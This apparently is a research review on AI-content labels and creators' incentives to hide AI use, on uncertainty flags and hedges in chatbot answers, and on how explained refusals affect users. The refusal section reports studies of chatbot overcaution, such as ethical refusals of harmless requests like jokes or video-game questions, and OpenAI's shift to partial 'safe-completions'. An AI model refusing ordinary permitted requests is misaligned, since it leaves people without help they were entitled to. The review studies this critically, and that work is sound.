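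The label on the AI image raised by only 5.8 percentage points the share of people who thought it was AI-made. If that belief lowers a person's chance of signing up by 10 points, the label should reduce the sign-up rate by about 0.6 points (0.058 × 10). The study could rule out only average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points, so it shows that this label had no large average effect, but a label that everyone noticed might have one.

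The 10-point gap may also have another cause, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. People who already distrusted the news site may have been quicker to call its picture fake. Participants also answered the question after deciding about the newsletter, so some may have judged the picture in a way that suited their decision.

Adena and colleagues also conclude that AI images increase demand by about 10 points when people fail to recognise them. But this figure compares people who mistook an AI image for a photograph with people who mistook a photograph for an AI image. It reflects the same gap between people who believe an image is a photograph and people who doubt it, and isn't evidence that AI images attract readers.

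### Why creators might hide AI use

If a label reduces engagement, a creator gains by leaving it off unless the platform is likely to notice. Suppose disclosure costs a share *f* of a post's engagement, the platform catches a share *q* of hidden AI posts, and getting caught costs a share *L*. Hiding pays if

*q* × *L* < *f*.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found that platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes in their sample, which is a rough guide to the chance of detection, *q*. With *q* at 33% and *f* at 7%, disclosure is worthwhile only if getting caught reduces a post's engagement by more than 21%. If the platform only adds the missing label, *L* is also 7%, and hiding reduces engagement by an average of just 2.3%.

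A penalty that gets honest creators to disclose AI use may not stop deceivers from hiding it. Suppose a platform removes every hidden AI post it catches, so *L* is 100%. A comedian then loses 33% of a post's value on average by hiding AI use and 7% by disclosing it, so the comedian is better off disclosing. For someone promoting a fake investment with an invented celebrity endorsement, an AI label might remove half the post's value. That person is still better off hiding it, since hiding loses 33% on average and disclosing loses 50%. Labels that depend on disclosure will therefore tend to mark honest creators' work and miss the posts that most need a warning.

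Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model in which creators also choose whether to use AI. They assume that viewers value labelled content less and punish creators caught hiding AI use. In the model, a platform gains from mandatory disclosure only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. If AI content is poor, disclosure mainly discourages AI use without improving what people see. If it is very good, the penalty from viewers keeps good work off the platform. Creators as a group lose in either case. The model is not based on data, so it is best read as an account of incentives, not a forecast.

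More precise wording could reduce the penalty for honest disclosure. The "AI-enhanced" label reduced engagement less than "AI-generated" did, and the Photoshop disclosure preserved viewers' bond with the creator. LeeYouk also describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money. But creators who choose their own wording can exaggerate their effort or play down AI's role.

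Delaying the label is a less attractive remedy. Seeger and colleagues found that people responded better to AI-enhanced posts when they learned about the AI only after viewing them. The timing made no difference for fully AI-generated posts. A late label may preserve engagement because people form their first impression without knowing about the AI.

Platforms have a similar conflict of interest, since they earn money from engagement. Michael Wessel, a researcher on the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make AI labels easy to overlook. He cites Meta figures showing that about 0.006% of users engaged with its labels. People can read a label without tapping it, so that figure doesn't show how many noticed the labels. YouTube, however, announced in May 2026 that it would make its labels easier to see by placing them directly below videos and on top of Shorts.

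### Who has to label what

Laws can require a label from the company that makes an AI tool, the person who posts the result or the platform that shows it. The EU, China and California assign this responsibility differently.

| Law | AI tool | Person who posts | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Must add a hidden mark | Must disclose deepfakes, unless the use is personal | Very large platforms must reduce serious risks, and labels are one listed way |
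| China | Must add hidden marks and, for some content, visible labels | Must declare AI content | Must check for marks and label AI content |
| California | Large providers must add a hidden mark and offer a visible one | No duty to label | Large platforms must show information from hidden marks from 2027 |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave tools already on the market until 2 December to comply. Professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Cropping a photograph or correcting its colours does not make it a deepfake, but changing a face or removing an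 object can.

Sandmann (2026) points out in *Mandatory AI labelling* that not every use of AI in marketing needs a visible label. The exemption for personal use is also wide, so someone who posts a deepfake as a hobby may have no duty under the Act to disclose it, while a company that posts one does. For those the rule covers, fines for some breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

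A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks but doesn't strictly require them. Unlike the AI Act, it also applies to fakes made without AI.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give duties to AI providers, platforms and users. A platform must check posts for the hidden mark that AI tools add, and label a post as AI-generated if it finds one. If there is no mark but the user declares AI use, the label says the post may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, the label says the post is suspected to be AI-generated. Unlike a single "AI-generated" label, these labels show readers how certain the platform is.

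California's AI Transparency Act relies mainly on AI tools to mark the content they generate. Since August 2026, AI providers with more than a million monthly users have had to embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must let users see the information in these marks and must not knowingly remove it.

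Hidden marks take the decision to disclose away from creators, so honest ones no longer lose out to rivals who use the same tool without disclosing it. But the marks work only if platforms read them. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content with standard marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of it and commonly removed the marks, so other platforms would have no marks to read if someone reposted the content.

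## Do uncertainty flags help people judge an AI answer?

People respond to an uncertainty flag whether or not the flagged answer is wrong, so flags can help them judge an AI's answers if they fall mainly on wrong ones. In one experiment, researchers added expressions of doubt only to an AI's mistakes, and people accepted far fewer of those mistakes while accepting almost as many of its correct choices. When the researchers instead placed the doubt according to the AI's own confidence, the benefit disappeared.

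Research on labels and warnings suggests that people would soon stop noticing a disclaimer under every answer, as they do with repeated security warnings. A flag on a single answer should make people less likely to accept that answer, as fact-check labels do for headlines. People may then assume that unflagged answers have passed a check, as they sometimes do with unlabelled posts.

A serious weakness of the comparison with fact-checks is that a fact-checker has investigated the claim, whereas an uncertainty flag usually comes from the same model that wrote the answer. Such a flag will miss some errors and mark some correct answers as uncertain. It is also easier to ignore a doubtful headline in a feed than a doubtful answer from a chatbot, because someone who has asked about a medicine, for example, still needs an answer.

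### What a flag can achieve

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A flag marks 12 of the wrong answers and 13 of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 13 | 48% |
| Not flagged | 8 | 67 | 11% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A user who rejects every flagged answer accepts 8 wrong answers instead of 20, but also rejects 13 correct ones. Doing so is probably worthwhile for drug doses but not for trivia questions.

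The flag is more useful for deciding which answers to check. A user who checks the 25 flagged answers finds 12 errors, compared with an average of 5 from checking 25 answers at random. If the checks on the flagged answers are reliable, the user keeps all 80 right answers and accepts only 8 wrong ones.

The danger is that the user stops checking unflagged answers. These do deserve more trust than before, but 8 of the 75 are still wrong. Whether the user accepts more errors depends on how many answers they used to check. Someone who checked 30% of answers at random caught about 6 of the 20 errors, and would now catch 12 by checking only the flagged answers. Someone who checked 80% caught about 16, and would also now catch 12. The break-even point is 60%, the share of errors that the flag catches, and few people probably check that many answers.

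### Disclaimers under every answer

A blanket disclaimer can't help readers decide which answers to check, because it marks right and wrong answers alike. It might still make people more careful in general. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

*The Transparency Trap* tested whether a more prominent disclaimer has more influence. Its 52 participants gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, health and AI. The disclaimer appeared in small type after the text, in bold after the text, in a banner above it, or not at all. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant.

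Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. They can't have been reporting a real effect, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the actual disclaimers did. The paper suggests that people have learned to ignore banners about AI, but the study didn't track what they looked at or whether their responses changed with repetition. The prediction that chatbot disclaimers lose their effect as people keep seeing them therefore still rests on research into security warnings and medical alerts.

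### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I’m Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often, had less confidence in the system and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Villavicencio and colleagues note that an impersonal hedge, which mentioned "an uncertainty", was less effective.

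Wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, since each phrase probably had only about 25 responses (all the percentages are multiples of four). But chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 96%.

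The same hedge can also discourage reliance less in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard trivia question and the opening words of an AI answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The English-Japanese bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness or habit. A company that tests a hedge on English speakers and then translates it could weaken the warning.

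Emphatic wording creates the opposite problem. Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk from an emphatic answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by the chance that someone relies on it. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 11.3% of emphatic English answers were wrong and people relied on 66.3% of emphatic answers, a risk of 7.5%. The Japanese figures were 14.9% and 78.9%, a risk of 11.7%. The estimate assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That is reasonable when they see only the opening words, but someone who reads a full answer might notice a mistake. Newer models may also be wrong less often.

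People relied most on plain answers, which contained neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty. They may have taken the missing hedge as a sign of reliability, or they may trust any direct answer. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing how much people rely on plain answers from a chatbot that sometimes hedges and on the same answers from one that never does.

### Confidence labels and percentages

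A separate label or percentage avoids some of the ambiguity of words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions on 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

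Some participants saw an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw links to sources or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the arbitrary labels changed ratings about as much as correctness did. The labels' effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. The study shows that people respond to confidence indicators, but it doesn't show that the indicators improve their judgment.

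The same response could be useful if the indicators were accurate. If every right answer were marked high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the two effects would add up, and the gap in ratings would roughly double to 0.3 points. Even then, people would rate many wrong answers as fairly accurate.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is unsurprising, since people who know whether an answer is right don't need an estimate. Trust still fell more for high-confidence answers (by 0.57 points, averaged over right and wrong answers) than for low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues think people punish confident errors more harshly, but trust in the high-confidence answers may also have started higher, leaving more room for it to fall.

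Interviews with eight AI users suggest that percentages can be ambiguous too. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "okay, you double-checked, you verified", and said she therefore wouldn't need to check, although no fact-check had taken place. Eight interviews can't show how common this misreading is.

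### Flags on words and reasoning steps

One score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A more detailed flag might, but Villavicencio and colleagues found that detail can make people less careful. They asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw an AI answer to each question, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

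A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- a percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
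| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading on words significantly increased agreement with the AI, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. No display significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly.

The unshaded words may have reassured people, which would fit the prediction that unflagged content looks checked. The shading was also a poor guide to truth, because a model can split its probability between "large" and "big" when the underlying fact is correct, or give a very high probability to a false date. Each group had only 48 people and the study made many comparisons, so the rise in agreement needs replication.

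The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They didn't agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, so its layout may have mattered as much as its percentages.

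More checking might not have helped much. One participant reported carefully verifying answers on the web and being very confident, but got only half of them right. To find the 12 errors among the 25 flagged answers in the example above, a user must be able to recognise an error after looking.

### Why a flag depends on calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70 in 100 should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence:

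ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *β*. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15.

Suppose a chatbot flags every answer in which its confidence is below 70%. If the model is overconfident, most of its wrong answers will score above that threshold and go unflagged. If it is underconfident, the flag will appear on nearly every answer and become another blanket disclaimer.

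For a flag to be useful, the model must be not only well calibrated but also less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing.

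In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to hedges. They collected human ratings of how much confidence different phrases convey and trained a small model to turn phrases into numbers. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Questions | Instruction | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
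|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (harder) | None | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| SimpleQA (harder) | Hedge when uncertain | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open (easier) | None | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| NQ-Open (easier) | Hedge when uncertain | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The instruction improved every figure. But on the easier questions, where the model was right nearly 60% of the time, its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Tao and colleagues found that more careful prompts and further training improved hedging, and newer models may hedge better without either.

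Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much a flag's accuracy matters to the person who sees it. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI chose one, without the person seeing its choice. In these recordings, the AI was right only about 36% of the time. They showed the exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who decided whether to accept each choice or step in.

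| What participants read | Wrong choices accepted | Right choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong choices only | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's confidence was low | 50% | 60% |

For the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong choices, which no real system could do. For the fourth row, they placed hedges using a measure of the AI's own uncertainty. Of the 42 choices hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all choices were wrong, so hedging at random would have been nearly as accurate.

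Those poorly placed hedges may have been worse than none. People accepted right choices 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw the description alone, but 10 points more often when it came with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When a right choice came with a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

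Across the full set of recordings, the model's average confidence (55%) was close to its accuracy (53%). But on the choices in the human study, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones (the area under the ROC curve was 0.50).

The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether people assume that unflagged answers have been checked. When hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the unhedged wrong choices, compared with 56% of the same choices when no choices were hedged. When the researchers placed the hedges accurately, acceptance of unhedged wrong choices fell from 51% to 37%. Accurate hedges may have made people more suspicious of the AI in general, enough to outweigh any reassurance from a missing hedge.

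The simplest improvement was to describe the chosen piece exactly, without estimating uncertainty. People could then compare it with what they had asked for. Acceptance of wrong choices fell by 21 points, while acceptance of right ones barely fell. A chatbot could do something similar by restating the question it has answered or showing the passage that supports a claim. This works only when the user knows enough to spot a mismatch.

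### Making people think before they accept

Friction can make people judge an answer without first identifying which ones are doubtful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. The study tested three steps meant to force people to think:

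- People made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. Overall, people relied less on wrong suggestions with the forcing steps than in the comparison groups, though they still accepted some that they would have avoided without AI.

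This result combines the three steps, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. It also doesn't show that a forcing step works better than an accurate confidence flag, because the comparison combines the confidence percentage with plain explanations.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid those designs. The designs also helped people who like effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may do least for the users most inclined to accept an answer without thinking.

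A more recent experiment with language models shows that an extra step can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two-thirds of the answers broke a requirement the participant could see. For example, one proposed waiting two weeks for a smart lock that had to be installed within a week.

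| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of both the correct and the flawed answers. The gap in acceptance between the two hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so the questions didn't make people better at telling them apart. The questions made people think about what they wanted rather than whether the answer met their requirements.

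Participants also accepted 60% of flawed answers when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed the assistant had taken more care over those parts. If so, content can look checked even without flags.

Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's claims helped them spot flawed ones. That agrees with the research on sharing, where an extra step helped most when it made people judge the post itself.

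Few people who ask a chatbot 20 questions a day would tolerate deciding first on every one. A chatbot could reserve the step for flagged answers, which would interrupt users on 25 of every 100 answers in the earlier example. But users would then skip the step on the same 8 errors that the flag misses.

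## Does explaining a refusal change what the user does next?

No study seems to have tested this directly. People dislike a refusal less when it comes with a reason, and less still when the chatbot answers part of the question, but those findings come from ratings and votes, which don't measure what users do next. Chat logs show that some people leave after a refusal, but not whether an explanation would have kept them.

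Research on warnings suggests that explaining a refusal will improve how people feel about it more than it changes what they do next. Explanations made people trust fact-checks slightly more, but in the study of full-screen warnings, explaining the danger did not detectably change whether people turned back.

Misinformation warnings are a weak comparison for explained refusals because a warning lets the user decide whether to continue, whereas in a refusal the assistant has already decided. What the user should do next depends on their aim. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose should rephrase the request to make the legitimate need clear, or find the information elsewhere, but someone who wants to poison a relative should give up.

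### Four ways to decline

A chatbot could turn down the earlier request for an email in a bank's name in any of four ways.

| Type | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write messages that impersonate a company." |
| Refusal with an alternative | "I can't write as your bank, but I can help you write to it." |
| Partial answer | A general description of how banks write to customers, with no message ready to send |

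In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful than the others, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. The sample was small (about 105 people, according to a later paper).

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in which 480 Americans each rated eight responses. Each request came with a harmless or harmful motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people.

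Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer. Bare refusals scored lowest, and partial answers reduced scores on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much, with refusals that gave a reason or an alternative in between. The motive participants were assigned to play made little difference overall. They preferred a full answer even when that motive was harmful, so a company that cared only about user satisfaction would never refuse a request.

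The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and didn't say that anything was missing. Some people may have liked these answers because they didn't notice the refusal. But a user with a legitimate need who doesn't notice the refusal has no reason to rephrase or look elsewhere, so the most popular response may not be the most useful.

### When a reason helps

Explaining refusals may help less when they are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 factual questions with an AI's responses. Some responses were true and others false, and most participants also saw refusals. Some refusals explained that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a five-point scale.

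| Refusals | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase in the second row was not statistically significant. People who saw two explained refusals got a different reason each time, while those who saw four got each reason twice, so repetition may have been the problem, as with security warnings that always look the same. More specific reasons might have kept working.

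People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even when the AI explained why it refused. They rated an AI that never refused slightly higher on average than one that occasionally refused and explained why (3.38 against 3.21), although half of the first AI's answers were false. Refusals also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, so there was no sign of an implied truth effect.

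These refusals were about missing knowledge. People seem to react worse when a chatbot refuses on ethical grounds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses to the same request. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16% and refusals for ethical reasons 8%. (The rest were losses or ties.)

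One possible reason is that an ethical refusal can sound like an accusation. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they open with an apology but then make moral judgments. Many Chatbot Arena users had probably done nothing to deserve such judgments. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

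Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. But length is only a rough proxy for explanation, and the voters could see another model's response beside the refusal, which someone using an ordinary chatbot can't.

### OpenAI's move to partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to answer in full or refuse. OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. First, a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent, so a model can give dangerous details to someone who sounds innocent and refuse someone who means no harm. Second, many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity, are safe to answer in general terms but not in detail.

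The new training rewards the model according to its response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed, dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1. A safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. A clear reason or a useful alternative also counts as helpful, so training rewards the model for explaining itself even when it can't answer at all.

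Under this policy, a question about how car thieves work gets a broad summary of well-known methods. Someone who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal, even if they ask for general information.

OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 real requests related to illegal activity. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version's in 30%.

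OpenAI's automated scoring also favoured the new method, but it gave every bare refusal the lowest possible helpfulness score, which guaranteed part of the gain. By the same scoring, the new method produced slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activity, although unsafe responses tended to be less harmful than before. Yuan and colleagues did not report what users did next, so we don't know whether a partial answer satisfied them or prompted them to ask for the rest.

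### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides the most direct evidence on behavior. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, in logs of real conversations with 15 models.

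People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot does, so measuring the effect of a refusal requires comparing similar requests. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but when Kireyev did this, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research sites, so the figures may not apply to the wider public.

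A user who writes again after a refusal may be explaining a legitimate purpose, pressing a harmful request or changing the subject. In one group of logs, from GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. If the user doesn't reply, they may have given up or gone to another chatbot.

Kireyev compared short and long refusals from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, but did not test explanations. Short refusals reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. That fits the idea that explanations keep people talking, but the model may have given long refusals to different kinds of requests than short ones, and a long refusal doesn't necessarily contain a useful reason.

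### Explained removals on Reddit

Users have no choice when a moderator removes their post, just as they have none when a chatbot refuses their request. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts to see whether explanations for removals were linked to how often people posted again and how often moderators removed those later posts. They conclude that educating users can improve a community more than punishing them.

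However, moderators did not choose at random which removals to explain. They may have given more explanations to newcomers who seemed willing to learn, and those people might have improved anyway. Later removals can also drop because people stop posting, so a drop alone doesn't show that their behavior improved.

One reason explanations might help is that people who don't know which rule they broke can't easily follow it next time. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

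The benefit for chatbots is uncertain for two reasons. Reddit users often return to the same community and can apply what they learned, but a chatbot user may never make a similar request again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) also found that explanations influenced other users who saw them, and chatbot refusals are usually private.

### Messages that deter

For people with a harmful aim, the closest evidence comes from warnings about illegal sexual material. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and Krone set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The participants were 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to visit the site, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups.

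| What they saw first | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|
| No message | 60% |
| Text saying that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal | 43% |
| The same text with an animation | 38% |

The text reduced attempts to enter by 17 percentage points, or 28%. The further 5-point reduction with the animation could easily be chance, because each group had only about 176 people. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates such messages as effective based on this trial and a similar one. The other trial, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 419 people who were trying to reach a fake site advertising "barely legal" pornography.

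The trial measured real behavior, which most studies of refusals do not. But it could not track the men who turned back, and they may have found similar material elsewhere. The message also warned of a crime, while a chatbot usually cites its company's rules, which people have much less reason to fear breaking.

### Mistaken users and determined ones

Someone with a legitimate need should benefit from being told what the problem is and what the chatbot can do instead. The Reddit survey suggests that many people would not understand the refusal otherwise. But rephrasing the request helps only if the chatbot responds to the new information. If it repeats the same refusal, the results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that the explanation will do little even to improve satisfaction.

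A determined user already knows that the request is harmful, so explaining the refusal gives them little reason to stop. The deterrence trial suggests that some less committed people would give up if the chatbot told them the act was illegal, although 43% of those who saw the trial's text warning still went ahead. Most of the protection against determined users has to come from withholding the dangerous information.

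A chatbot that explains its refusals gives the same explanation to people with legitimate needs and people with harmful aims. Suppose it refuses 70 of the first group and 30 of the second, and the explanation leads an extra 10% of each group to try again. Seven more people get another chance at legitimate help, and three more pursue a harmful request. The explanation does more good than harm if the chatbot still withholds the dangerous details from those three, but it may do more harm than good if the chatbot reveals them.

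A company could test these predictions by refusing every dangerous request and randomly varying only the wording of the refusal, then recording who rephrased, who changed the subject and who left. This would be safer than testing the effect of refusal itself, which would require answering some dangerous requests for comparison. The company would still need another method, such as a follow-up survey, to learn whether the users who left had given up or gone elsewhere.
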